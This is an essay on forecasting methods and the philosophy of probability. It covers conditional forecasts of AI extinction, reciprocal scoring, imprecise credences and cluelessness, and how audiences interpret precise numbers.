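McCaslin and colleagues tried to find out which questions matter with conditional forecasts, or estimates of how likely one thing is if another happens. They interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters about which events would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did or didn't happen.

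Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance and some warning event a 10% chance. If the event happens, they would raise their extinction estimate to 5.5%, and if it doesn't, they would lower it to 0.5%. On average, learning whether the event happened would change their estimate by 0.9 percentage points, almost as much as the original 1%. An event that would raise their estimate just as much but had only a one-in-a-million chance of happening would be nearly useless as a forecasting question.

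The superforecasters judged that the parity exam question would provide 0.14% of the maximum possible information about extinction. The highest-rated question, about AI causing large numbers of deaths and governments failing to respond effectively, scored 6.34%. On average, the new questions that would resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting sites.

The ratings were unreliable, however. One person's extreme answer produced much of the top score. Most of the questions had also been rated in an earlier, faster round, and for the 2030 questions the correlation between the two rounds was only 0.03. Every rater in the first round gave zero to a question about AI revenue that came second in the later round. The study's evidence that popular questions help little in forecasting extinction is stronger than its evidence about which questions would help more.

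Some ideas also changed a great deal when they were turned into questions. One expert worried about a future in which most people imagine that most of their communication is with an AI. This became a set of conditions that included Americans aged 15 to 64 spending an average of more than 300 minutes a day communicating with a single AI system. Another expert wanted to know whether politicians would pay attention to AI safety. One condition in the resulting question compared how often members of Congress mention the subject with how often they mentioned Covid in 2021. A third idea, that attitudes would remain blasé, never became a question.

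### Predicting other people's answers

Forecasters can also work on a question that will never resolve if they are rewarded for predicting each other's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method in which organisers recruit people with strong track records and divide them into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns a larger reward for a closer prediction. If everyone expects the others to look for the truth, the best strategy is to look for it too.

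But people could also agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win only if they all give the same number. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious work. If all three say zero, none of them gains by changing their answer alone. The lazy answers stop being stable if everyone both knows that at least one person always works hard and believes that hard work leads to the same number.

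In their first experiment, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, to ordinary scoring against real outcomes, or to a group with no reward for accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. In the second experiment, superforecasters ranked 13 American policies by how many Covid deaths they would prevent. A review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), considers the results promising but points out that nobody could observe the true answers in the second experiment, so that experiment only demonstrates how the method works in practice. It also questions how closely the set-up of the first experiment matched reciprocal scoring.

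The method has a known weakness with private information. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language can expect to score better by ignoring it if nobody in the other group will have seen it. To reduce this problem, Karger and colleagues recommend large groups. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

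A bigger group doesn't help if hard work leads people to different answers. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that effort brings forecasters of AI extinction any closer to the truth. The last tournament supports their doubt, since months of argument changed few minds. They add that the medians published afterward now give people an easy number to match. Reciprocal scoring seems most useful for questions such as the effect of a policy on deaths, where the answer is hidden but people broadly agree on what would count as evidence.

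It is easy to mistake a forecast of opinions for a forecast of events, as LEAP did in 2025. Its survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked experts what *percentage of the panel* would choose each one in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. LEAP's first report wrongly stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any software engineer by 2030.

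Two people with very different beliefs could both have answered 23%:

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that progress is rapid | 10% | 40% |
| Share of the panel choosing "rapid" if it is | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the panel choosing "rapid" if it isn't | 20% | 5% |
| Expected share choosing "rapid" | 5% + 18% = 23% | 20% + 3% = 23% |

The expected share is the best answer if the organisers score people by squared error, as LEAP does. If they scored by absolute error, the second person should have answered 5%, the share in the likelier case. Probably few respondents worked this out, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread the question. Two readers noticed the mistake, and the institute corrected its report.

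The institute asked in this way because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes. It also trusted the panel's collective verdict more than any individual's. One critic suggested asking first how likely rapid progress is and then what the panel will say. The first answer would show what people believe, and the institute could score the second. LEAP's 2026 question about AGI is clearer because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, though the outcome still depends on the panel's judgment as well as on the technology.

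### Rigour, relevance and trust

Tetlock and his colleagues call the underlying problem the "rigor-relevance gap". Rigorous questions, which have clear answers that arrive soon enough to score forecasters, are often not the relevant ones that would help somebody make a decision. The early tournaments favoured rigour because, as Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain, the programme was meant to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgments, which required questions that would resolve quickly.

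Rewording a question can't always make its answer observable. Suppose a government wants to know whether a mask mandate would reduce deaths from Covid. Forecasters could estimate deaths if the government introduces a mandate and if it doesn't. But a government is more likely to introduce one when the epidemic is severe. As Karger and colleagues explain, someone could correctly predict more deaths with a mandate while believing that mandates save lives. Karger and colleagues would instead ask what would happen if the mandate began at once, with everything else the same. The government needs that answer, but nobody will ever see what happens both with and without the mandate in the same circumstances.

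Rigorous rules can also fail. Metaculus asked when an AI program would be better than humans at forecasting on the site. The forecasters' estimate was August 2032, but Metaculus annulled the question, so it will never count toward anyone's forecasting record.

Despite these difficulties, institutions often rely on numbers rather than judgment, and the historian Theodore Porter explains why in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). He calls quantification a "technology of distance" because strangers who have no reason to trust each other can check a calculation that follows fixed rules. Porter argues that officials adopt such rules mainly when they are weak and under attack.

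His best-known example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. A 1936 law allowed federal flood-control projects only if their benefits exceeded their costs. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies challenged the Corps's figures, and over the following decades the Corps made its rules for calculating them more and more uniform. French state engineers could use economic calculations with more discretion because their elite status gave them more authority.

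An official who says that AI is "close to human level" has to defend that judgment personally, while one who cites a 96% forecast from 2,800 people can point to a public rule and a public count. The pressure that Porter describes therefore pushes officials towards the exam and away from the harder question of what machines can do in a hospital or a school. Fixed rules still have an advantage, because they stop an official from waiting until 2040 and then choosing whichever definition of "parity" fits the policy.

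## Whether a reasonable belief must be a single probability

A fixed rule can make an official publish a single number without making anyone believe it. Asked for the chance that machines will match human intelligence by 2040, a careful person might prefer to answer "somewhere between 20% and 70%". Savage's theorem seems to rule this out, because anyone whose choices meet his conditions acts as if they had exactly one probability for every event. In 1961, the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described some simple bets on which many sensible people break those conditions.

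### Ellsberg's urn

An urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one marble at random, and a winning bet pays $100.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Blue | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red, whose chance they know, than on blue, whose chance they don't. Many of the same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", again choosing the bet whose chance they know.

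The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), by Seamus Bradley, explains why no single probability fits these choices. Let r, b and y be a person's probabilities for red, blue and yellow. Preferring red to blue means r > b. Preferring "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" means b + y > r + y, so b > r. No numbers satisfy both conditions, so an exact probability for blue that the person can't put into words wouldn't explain the choices either. Ellsberg reported that Savage himself was dismayed to find that he wanted to choose this way.

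All these people may be making a mistake, as the American decision theorist Howard Raiffa argued in 1961 with a coin example. Suppose you bet on red if the coin lands heads and on "blue or yellow" if it lands tails. Whichever marble comes out, you have a one-half chance of winning. If you instead use the coin to choose between the two less popular bets, blue and "red or yellow", you again have a one-half chance whichever marble comes out. Someone who prefers the popular bet in each pair ought to prefer the first arrangement, but the two arrangements are equally good.

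Another explanation is that people suspect a trick, because in real life a stranger who offers a bet on blue may know something about the urn. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2009 that such suspicion can produce Ellsberg's pattern in people who have ordinary, exact probabilities. Some experiments have also found the pattern to be less common than people often assume. The urn example therefore doesn't prove that exact probabilities are unreasonable, though it does show that a lack of information about the odds can affect people's choices in a way that one number can't represent.

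### A committee of probabilities

The urn could contain any number of blue marbles from 0 to 60. Each number gives a different probability function, which assigns a chance to each of red, blue and yellow. Someone who sees no reason to pick one of these 61 functions could keep them all. Such a set of probability functions is called an imprecise credence.

Philosophers often compare the set to a committee. Each member has an exact opinion about everything, and the person holds only the opinions that all the members share. All 61 members give red a chance of one-third, so the person's credence in red is exactly one-third. The chances they give blue range from 0 to two-thirds. When new evidence arrives, each member updates separately by the usual laws of probability.

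Summarizing the set by the range of chances for each color loses information. Blue and yellow both range from 0 to two-thirds, but their chances add up to two-thirds in every member of the set, so they can't both be two-thirds at once.

Representing belief as a set of probabilities can explain Ellsberg's choices. Suppose a person judges each bet by the probability in the set that gives it the lowest chance of winning. They then value the bet on red at a one-third chance, the bet on blue at zero, "blue or yellow" at two-thirds, and "red or yellow" at one-third.

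### Why thin evidence may not support one number

The best-known example comes from an opponent of imprecise credences, the philosopher Adam Elga. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), a stranger on the street pulls a regular tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Probabilities of 18%, 54% and 91% that the next object will be toothpaste all seem arbitrary, and a range, such as 10% to 80%, seems more natural.

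Even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computers would apparently have no grounds for choosing 54% without further evidence about the bag. The American philosopher James Joyce therefore called imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence" in 2005. On his view, a range describes the evidence about the bag correctly, and narrowing it to 54% adds something that the evidence doesn't contain.

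A traditional reply is that people who know nothing should spread their belief evenly over the possibilities, but the result can depend on how they describe those possibilities. Suppose you know only that a car covered 60 km at a steady speed between 30 and 60 km/h. If you treat all speeds as equally likely, there is a 50% chance that it went faster than 45 km/h and so took less than 80 minutes. But the same range of speeds means the journey took between 60 and 120 minutes, and if you treat all *times* as equally likely, the chance that it took less than 80 minutes is only one in three. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and other defenders of imprecise credences use this problem to argue that a single probability function can't represent complete suspension of judgment. Climate scientists face the problem in practice, since they can describe the same property of a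 cloud by how fast its ice falls or how long the ice stays up.

Even when the probability of each event is known exactly, the probability that they all happen can be uncertain within a range. If two events have chances p and q, and nobody knows how they are connected, the chance that both happen is at least p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and q. For chances of 60% and 70%, the range is 30% to 60%. In the mortgage example, where each of four regions had a 3% chance of widespread defaults, the chance of widespread defaults in all four could be anything from 0 to 3%.

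Imprecise beliefs also behave differently from a belief of exactly 50%. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if the next object is toothpaste and another pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. Someone who thinks both chances are exactly 50% will switch to the coin as soon as its prize rises to $101. Someone who can't compare the two chances may still be unable to choose. (Raz used the same test to show that two lives can be neither equal nor ranked.)

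Exact credences can still be reasonable when the evidence is good. Elga gives the example of a biased coin that has landed heads in 83% of several thousand tosses. Both sides agree that the probability assigned to heads on the next toss should be very close to 83%, but they disagree about the bag.

### Two bets that together cannot lose

Elga thinks imprecise credences fail when people have to act on them. Suppose someone will offer you two bets on rain tomorrow, one right after the other. You know about both in advance, you care only about money, and your opinion about the rain won't change between the bets.

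- **Bet A:** you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't.
- **Bet B:** you win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't.

If you take both, you gain $5 whatever the weather. Refusing both would be silly, although you might reasonably take only one if you had a strong opinion about whether it will rain.

Suppose bet A wins you $15 if it stays dry and loses you $10 if it rains, and bet B wins you $15 if it rains and loses you $10 if it stays dry. People with exact credences never refuse both bets. If your probability of rain is p, you expect to gain 15 − 25p dollars from bet A and 25p − 10 from bet B, so A is worth taking if p is below 60% and B if p is above 40%. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions.

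Now suppose that your credence in rain runs from 10% to 80%.

| Committee member's chance of rain | Expected gain from A | Expected gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | −$7.50 |
| 80% | −$5 | $10 |

The committee is divided over each bet, so it seems that you may take or refuse each one as you like. If so, a person with imprecise probabilities may refuse both and give up the sure $5 that Elga's bookmaker offers. De Finetti's bookmaker, by contrast, imposed a sure loss on people with incoherent probabilities.

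Elga considers several ways to avoid this problem. One is to use the middle of your range and bet as if the chance of rain were 45%. You would then value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, and if the evidence can justify that exact price, it is hard to see why it can't justify an exact probability. Another is that refusing bet A could make you more confident of rain, so that you take bet B. But refusing a bet teaches you nothing about the weather, and people don't become more confident of rain because they chose to wear a raincoat.

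You could also adopt a rule that anyone who refuses bet A must take bet B. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Bet B offers her the same gains and losses whether she has refused bet A or never heard of it, so Elga sees no reason why she should be free to refuse bet B in one case but not the other. He concludes that perfectly rational people have exact credences about everything.

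Two years later, Elga (2012) withdrew part of the argument in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepting that people who judge their options by the worst expected result will take both bets if they think ahead. If you have taken bet A, you would also take bet B, because the two together guarantee $5, while bet A alone has a worst expected result of −$5. If you have refused bet A, you would also refuse bet B, because bet B alone has a worst expected result of −$7.50, and you would end with nothing. Since you can foresee this, you take bet A to get the $5.

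Other philosophers defend the person who refuses both bets. Bradley and Katie Steele argued in 2014 that a decision rule can reasonably permit this. Each refusal is defensible given what the person believes, and Elga admits that he has no further argument against someone who finds the combination acceptable. The problem arises only when the person decides on the bets separately. If they came as a single package, every committee member would expect a gain of $5 and nobody would refuse it.

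The encyclopedia adds that Elga's argument, if it worked, would also require an exact ranking of every pair of lives, because people who can't rank a long life with few friends against a shorter one with many could also make a series of choices that leaves them worse off than another series would have. Most philosophers don't draw that conclusion. I find this reply convincing as a defence of imprecise *belief*, but someone who has to act on such beliefs still needs to plan ahead or accept occasionally missing out on $5.

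### Learning that makes a belief vaguer

The philosopher Roger White published a different objection in 2010, which the stranger's bag can illustrate. The stranger knows what he will pull out next. He paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. He then writes the true answer, either "toothpaste" or "not toothpaste", on the heads side and the false answer on the tails side. He tosses the coin, and it lands with "toothpaste" facing up.

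Before the toss, you gave heads exactly 50%. Now you know that the coin landed heads if and only if the next object is toothpaste, so your credence in heads must equal your credence in toothpaste, which runs from 10% to 80%. Learning something has made your belief vaguer, which philosophers call dilation. If "not toothpaste" had faced up, your credence in heads would have spread to 20% to 90%. White used a claim you know nothing about, so your credence in heads spreads from 50% to the entire range from 0 to 100% whichever side comes up.

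This seems absurd, since the word on a painted coin doesn't seem to be evidence about whether it landed heads. It also conflicts with reflection, the attractive principle that if you know what you will believe tomorrow, after learning more, you should believe it already. In White's version, you know before the toss that your credence in heads will soon be 0–100%, so reflection implies that it should be 0–100% now, but it is still 50%.

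Joyce's reply is that the word does tell each committee member something. For a member who gives toothpaste a chance x, the coin shows "toothpaste" and lands heads with chance x/2. The coin shows "toothpaste" half the time overall, so the chance of heads given that word is

(x/2) / (1/2) = x

A member who is 80% sure of toothpaste should therefore become 80% sure of heads, and one who is 10% sure of toothpaste should drop to 10% for heads. The word is irrelevant only to a member who gives toothpaste exactly 50%. If the members were separate people with exact credences, they would start out agreeing about heads and end up disagreeing, and nobody would say any of them had made a mistake.

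The conflict with reflection is also less direct than it looks. Each member obeys the principle, since the chances they might give to heads after the toss average 50%. The two possible states of belief after the toss have the same range for heads, but they are different states, because a member who would move to 80% after seeing one word would move to 20% after seeing the other.

These replies explain dilation but don't make it harmless. Suppose someone sells you a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. Before you see the coin, you expect to gain 10 cents. But whichever word you then see, you will refuse the ticket if you follow a cautious rule that judges each option by the committee member who expects least from it. You would therefore do better to pay a few cents not to look. Elga's errata mention this drawback of the rule, which avoids the objection based on his bets.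 The British statistician I. J. Good proved that, for people with exact credences, free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, examine whether one could avoid the problem by changing how the committee updates or by ruling out some starting sets.

Another difficulty is that evidence may fail to narrow a very wide range. Suppose a piece of evidence is ten times as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. A committee whose members' probabilities range from 1% to 99% moves to a range of about 9% to 99.9%, so it has learned something. But a committee that covers everything from 0 to 100% will still do so however much evidence of this kind it receives. Peter Walley, a statistician who did much to develop the theory, accepted this as a result of starting from total ignorance and recommended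 ranges that are nearly complete instead.

Scoring may be the most practical problem with letting forecasters give ranges. The Brier and log scores reward people for reporting exactly the probability they believe. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) draws on a theorem that no score can do the same for imprecise probabilities. A tournament that let people answer "10% to 80%" would therefore have no comparable way to encourage honest ranges.

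### One number and the evidence behind it

Many people who reject imprecise credences agree that the 54% figure for the bag leaves out something important, but they would keep the number and describe the evidence separately.

Keynes had the basic idea in 1921. New evidence may raise or lower a probability, but in either case "something seems to have increased", and he called it the weight of the evidence. A coin's record shows the difference. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, and nobody has ever tossed another coin, whose bias could be anything. If every possible bias is equally likely at the start, the chance of heads after h heads in n tosses is

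(h + 1)/(n + 2)

| | Familiar coin | Untossed coin |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads now | 501/1,002 = 50% | 1/2 = 50% |
| After one more head | 502/1,003 ≈ 50.05% | 2/3 ≈ 67% |
| After ten more heads | 511/1,012 ≈ 50.5% | 11/12 ≈ 92% |

The two coins differ in what the American philosopher Brian Skyrms calls resilience. A resilient probability changes little when new evidence comes in. The person's exact beliefs already include this difference, because they determine what the person would think after seeing ten heads, so representing it doesn't require a set of probabilities.

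Resilience matters for decisions whenever people can learn before they act. A ticket that pays $1 for correctly calling the next toss is worth 50 cents for either coin. If you can first watch one toss of the untossed coin, you can call the same side again and be right two times in three, so the ticket is worth 67 cents. Watching a toss of the familiar coin adds almost nothing to the ticket's value.

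In 2020, the researcher Gregory Lewis advised forecasters to report the resilience of an estimate, or how much further thought could change it, instead of using a range or a vague word. Someone who feels unsure about a best guess of 37% should still say 37% and add, for example, that another hour of thought could easily double or halve it, rather than say "about 40%" or "fairly unlikely". A listener then learns both the best guess and how much it might be worth investigating further.

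*You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, by Clifton, tests the view that a reasonable belief must be a single probability, using the example of a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Clifton argues that anyone who finds those digits silly already accepts that beliefs can be imprecise, and that the only remaining question is how imprecise. A reader of the post replied that 0.5 is just as exact a number. The reader said the longer number is silly because it suggests far more resilience than any rain forecast has, and because no real decision would depend on the extra digits.

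Carr (2020) argues for a more theoretical version of the middle position, in which people with unspecific evidence can have an exact credence and also be uncertain which credence their evidence supports. This would explain why 54% feels arbitrary for the bag without requiring the person to hold many probabilities at once.

Resilience does not justify Ellsberg's choices, however, so anyone who thinks it reasonable to prefer red needs another argument. There is only one draw from the urn, and nobody learns anything before betting, so a person who gives blue an unresilient probability of one-third should value the bets on blue and red equally.

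A range can't measure the weight of evidence on its own either. If one reliable witness tells you that a coin favours heads and an equally reliable one tells you that it favours tails, you have more evidence than before, but your range may be wide. After White's toss, the range is wide because of how the puzzle is set up. A range can also be wide because there is little evidence, so a listener who hears "10% to 80%" still has to ask why the range is so wide.

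### Probability and confidence

Intelligence analysts already attach levels of confidence to their judgments. Jeffrey Friedman, who led the study of rounded forecasts, and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, one of his co-authors there, argued in 2018 that "confidence" itself covers three separate things:

- how reliable the available evidence is;
- how widely reasonable people's estimates differ;
- how far new information could move the estimate.

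In 2011, President Barack Obama had to decide whether to send soldiers to a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. His advisers' estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there ran from about 40% to 95%, and Obama remarked that it was basically a coin toss. The range showed that his advisers read the evidence differently, but to decide whether to wait, Obama also needed to know whether another month of watching the house was likely to change anyone's estimate. If it wasn't, waiting would only have increased the risk of a leak. A single label such as "moderate confidence" doesn't distinguish how much advisers disagree from how much new evidence might change their estimates. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiments, each of the three kinds of confidence had its own effect on how national security professionals judged a proposed action, so such people can apparently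 use the distinctions if analysts report them.

Scott Alexander's 2024 post on Astral Codex Ten defends giving a single probability on its own. After coins of known and unknown bias, he describes a third case. He has sorted the possible outcomes of some event, perhaps a spin of a roulette wheel or a US presidential election, into two groups called "heads" and "tails", without saying which outcomes are in which group. He argues that you should still say 50% even though you know almost nothing about the event, because a probability describes the balance between the outcomes, not how much anyone knows.

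He points out that ordinary answers, like probabilities, don't show how much evidence supports them. He says no when asked whether vaccines cause autism, and also when asked whether drinking monkey blood does. Dozens of excellent studies support the first answer, while he gives the second because nobody has ever suggested the link and it would be strange if it were true. Nobody complains that "no" doesn't show this difference. He would just as willingly give both claims a probability of 0.001%.

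I think Alexander is right about this, but his third case is easier than the ones people argue about because he assigned the labels arbitrarily, which makes the two sides symmetrical. The stranger's bag has no such symmetry. If you treat "toothpaste" and "anything else" as equally likely for the next object, the probability of toothpaste is 50%, but if you divide the possibilities into toothpaste, sea creatures and everything else, it is a third.

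Alexander makes a similar argument about AI. He writes that someone with no knowledge at all should give a 50% chance that AI can destroy the world, and that people reject this figure because they do know things, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world. In his view, they should weigh everything they know and report the probability they reach. Joyce could accept all of this except the last step. If the same person could have reached 5% or 20% after weighing the same arguments equally carefully, Joyce would report the range.

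### Clueless about the long run

For most decisions, the two sides recommend much the same action. The dispute matters more when a small change in probability would reverse the decision, and some philosophers think this happens whenever people try to consider all the consequences of their actions.

The British philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two versions of the problem in 2016. In the first, you help someone across a road and may delay the traffic by a few seconds. The delay could change when some of the drivers conceive children, and so which people exist for centuries afterwards. These effects may be far larger than the good you did, but you have no reason to expect them to be good rather than bad. The delay is as likely to prevent a future tyrant as to lead to one. Greaves thinks we can reasonably let such effects cancel out.

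She finds other cases harder. Suppose a charity hands out bed nets that protect children from malaria. The children who survive may have families of their own, or their parents may choose to have fewer children. A change in population could affect wages, natural resources, technology and politics. There are real arguments on both sides, but they don't mirror each other, so symmetry doesn't make them cancel.

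In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2020), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen used imprecise credences to compare the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Some reasonable probability functions imply that bed nets do more good in the very long run, and others imply the opposite. If a person should prefer one option only when every one of these functions favors it, they have no reason based on total consequences to choose the bed nets.

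An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Say that a donation does 1 unit of good now, and that its long-run effects will be either 1,000 units of good, with probability p, or 1,000 units of harm. Its expected value is

1 + 1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = 2,000p − 999

| Chance that the long-run effects are good | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 49% | −19 |
| 49.9% | −1 |
| 50% | +1 |
| 51% | +21 |

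Someone whose credence runs from 49% to 51% can't tell whether the donation does more good than harm. An exact credence always gives an answer, but the answer depends on the difference between 49.9% and 50%, which is far finer than even superforecasters can reliably distinguish on questions that resolve within months. The extra digits therefore affect a real decision here, contrary to the reply to Clifton's friend that they never do.

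Many readers take Mogensen's conclusion as a reason to reject imprecise credences, because they are sure that giving out bed nets does more good than granting wishes. They may well be right about the good that both charities do this decade, but their certainty is harder to defend when it extends to effects over the next thousand years.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Ellsberg at least told people which colours were in the urn. Before the stranger opened his bag, hardly anyone would have put a live jellyfish on a list of what might come out. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, builds an argument on this kind of ignorance, which he calls unawareness. It is addressed to people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant, and has three premises:

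1. To prefer one action to another on these grounds, you need a reason to expect that an idealised version of yourself, who could add up all the consequences, would find it better.
2. If your understanding of the consequences is too coarse, you have no such reason in either direction.
3. Your understanding of the consequences of any action for the whole future is that coarse, partly because many of the possibilities have never occurred to you.

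It follows that nobody can justify preferring one action over another by their total consequences. DiGiovanni thinks some things still matter, because people can have reasons to be honest or compassionate that don't depend on the distant future.

One reply is that the unknown consequences should cancel out, since nobody knows whether they are good or bad. DiGiovanni answers that discovering a new possibility would upset this balance, because it should also change what people expect of the possibilities still undiscovered. For example, after finding the jellyfish, you should expect stranger things from the bag. This shows that the balance can be lost, but it seems less clear that assuming it beforehand was unreasonable, since a person with exact credences also expects to revise them after learning something.

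Gregory Lewis and others have suggested that people's best guesses about the long run are probably at least slightly better than chance, which would be enough to guide decisions. DiGiovanni replies that the evidence for this comes from short-range forecasting, and that the possibilities people think of are a biased sample, perhaps because they think first of the ones that interest them. He claims only that nobody knows how to weigh these considerations against each other, not that the guesses are worse than chance.

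The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that people are unaware of many things in everyday life and still make sensible choices. DiGiovanni replies that everyday choices differ because people understand the relevant mechanisms much better and haven't repeatedly discovered considerations that made a seemingly good plan look bad. He would suspend judgment when the comparison between options depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. This test is principled, but it doesn't establish how many decisions fail it.

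Grilo (2026) uses Elga's two bets against the argument, so this objection is only as strong as Elga's case. *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) is more constructive. It treats unawareness as a shortage of thinking time, where people know the relevant facts but haven't yet worked out everything that follows from them. In this model, people can estimate and limit how much they are still missing. The model fits a chess player who hasn't yet noticed a good move better than it fits the jellyfish, because nobody could have discovered the jellyfish by thinking about toothpaste.

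In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do good as effectively as possible, held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. It drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). Elliott Thornley won the first prize of $2,500, but the judges withheld a special prize of up to $50,000. The judges were DiGiovanni himself, Clifton and Mogensen, who had all written in support of imprecise credences or cluelessness, so their verdict doesn't show that the argument has survived neutral examination.

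DiGiovanni also suggests testing forecasting methods in several fields, some where unforeseen considerations have often emerged and some where they rarely have. If a method stays accurate even where such surprises are common, there would be somewhat more reason to trust its forecasts about a future full of them.

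## What audiences infer from an exact percentage

People often hear a probability without being told where it came from. In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Gregory Lewis imagines someone saying there is a 12% chance of the UN declaring a famine in South Sudan this year. The speaker may have made the figure up on the spot, but a listener could take it to be accurate to the nearest percentage point. Someone with a detailed model of harvests and food prices might also say 12%, so the listener has to guess how the figure was produced.

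Lowenthal worried that policymakers would see precision that does not exist. Psychologists have tested whether people treat exact numbers as a sign of competence, though mostly with prices, distances and repair times.

### Narrow and wrong, or wide and right

In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) gave people two estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and told them that the right answer was 159. Only the second range contains it, but 90% of the participants thought the first was the better estimate. On another question, the true figure was $22.5 billion, and 80% preferred "$18–20 billion" to "$20–40 billion".

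This preference makes some sense, because the first estimate misses by only nine countries, while the listener learns almost nothing from "50–300". Yaniv and Foster concluded that people trade accuracy against informativeness. They measured a range's error by dividing the distance between the truth and the middle of the range by the width of the range. "120–140" then has an error of 29/20, or about 1.5, and "130–132" has an error of 28/2, or 14. Both miss the truth by about the same amount, but the second range is ten times as precise. On this measure, excessive precision does count against a speaker once the answer is known.

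However, the outcome may not be known until much later. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, point out that a speaker immediately gets credit for being informative but loses credit for being wrong only when somebody can check. *Boundary effect* (2018) argues that wide ranges may look better in hindsight because they cover so many outcomes. A commentator who talks about the next 20 years has little reason to give a wide range and wait for that credit.

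People seem to follow the same conversational habit even when someone asks them not to. In the 1997 paper, researchers asked 43 students for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answer, but only 43% of the ranges did. A typical student would have had to make every range 17 times wider to be right 95% of the time.

### Thirty days or a month

People can also infer an unstated range from an exact number. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, asked 267 people on a university campus to imagine that their car needed complicated repairs. The garage said the work would take "1 month", "30 days" or "31 days", and the participants gave the shortest and longest waits they thought possible. The gap between the two averaged 24.8 days for "1 month" but only 20.6 for "30 days" and 20.3 for "31 days".

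In a second experiment, 90 marketing students read about a construction project and circled the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar.

| Announced duration | Average gap between earliest and latest dates |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 140 days |
| 12 months | 105 days |
| 52 weeks | 84 days |

The effect in the car experiment was modest, roughly 0.3 standard deviations if the three groups were of similar size, and the comparisons were only just statistically significant. The difference was larger in the construction experiment, but that experiment had only about 30 students for each version. The direction of the effect is therefore more trustworthy than its exact size in either experiment.

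Zhang and Schwarz explain the results with the philosopher Paul Grice's theory that listeners expect speakers to give as much detail as they can support and no more. A friend who says she will arrive "in 2 hours" can turn up half an hour late without surprising anyone. If she says "in 115 minutes", people will wonder what happened to her if she is that late.

The theory predicts that precision should have less influence on listeners who doubt the speaker. Later experiments in the same paper supported this, as the effect disappeared when the speaker seemed uninformed about the topic or untrustworthy. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) extended the argument from units of time to precise and rounded numbers in general. An exact percentage should therefore have little effect when it comes from someone people already distrust, but when it comes from a respected economist, it could lead people to assume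 a calculation that the economist never made.

Precision also affects whose advice people take. In 2014, Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer published two experiments, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*. In the first, volunteers read other people's answers to geography questions and judged those who gave more digits to be more confident. In the second, according to InvestmentNews in *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, 163 paid participants played a price-guessing game. They saw audience suggestions such as "$60" or "$63" and chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds, preferring those who had given exact prices.

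None of these experiments compared a 60% chance with a 63% chance. Their results may not fully apply to percentages, because someone who says "63%" acknowledges a 37% chance of the opposite, while someone who says "$63" expresses no doubt. Listeners' conclusions about precise and approximate speakers also depended on the situation in two experiments reported in *Context, precision, and social perception*.

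### Is precision a good sign?

Audiences would be right to trust precise people if those people were more accurate. In 2011, Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that estimates with more significant figures tended to be more accurate, and that the number of figures gave information about accuracy that people's own confidence ratings did not.

*Inferring accuracy for judges and items* reports five experiments in which people answered general-knowledge questions with ranges. People tended to give narrower ranges on the questions they got right, but those who gave narrower ranges overall were right less often, partly because a narrower range covers fewer possible answers.

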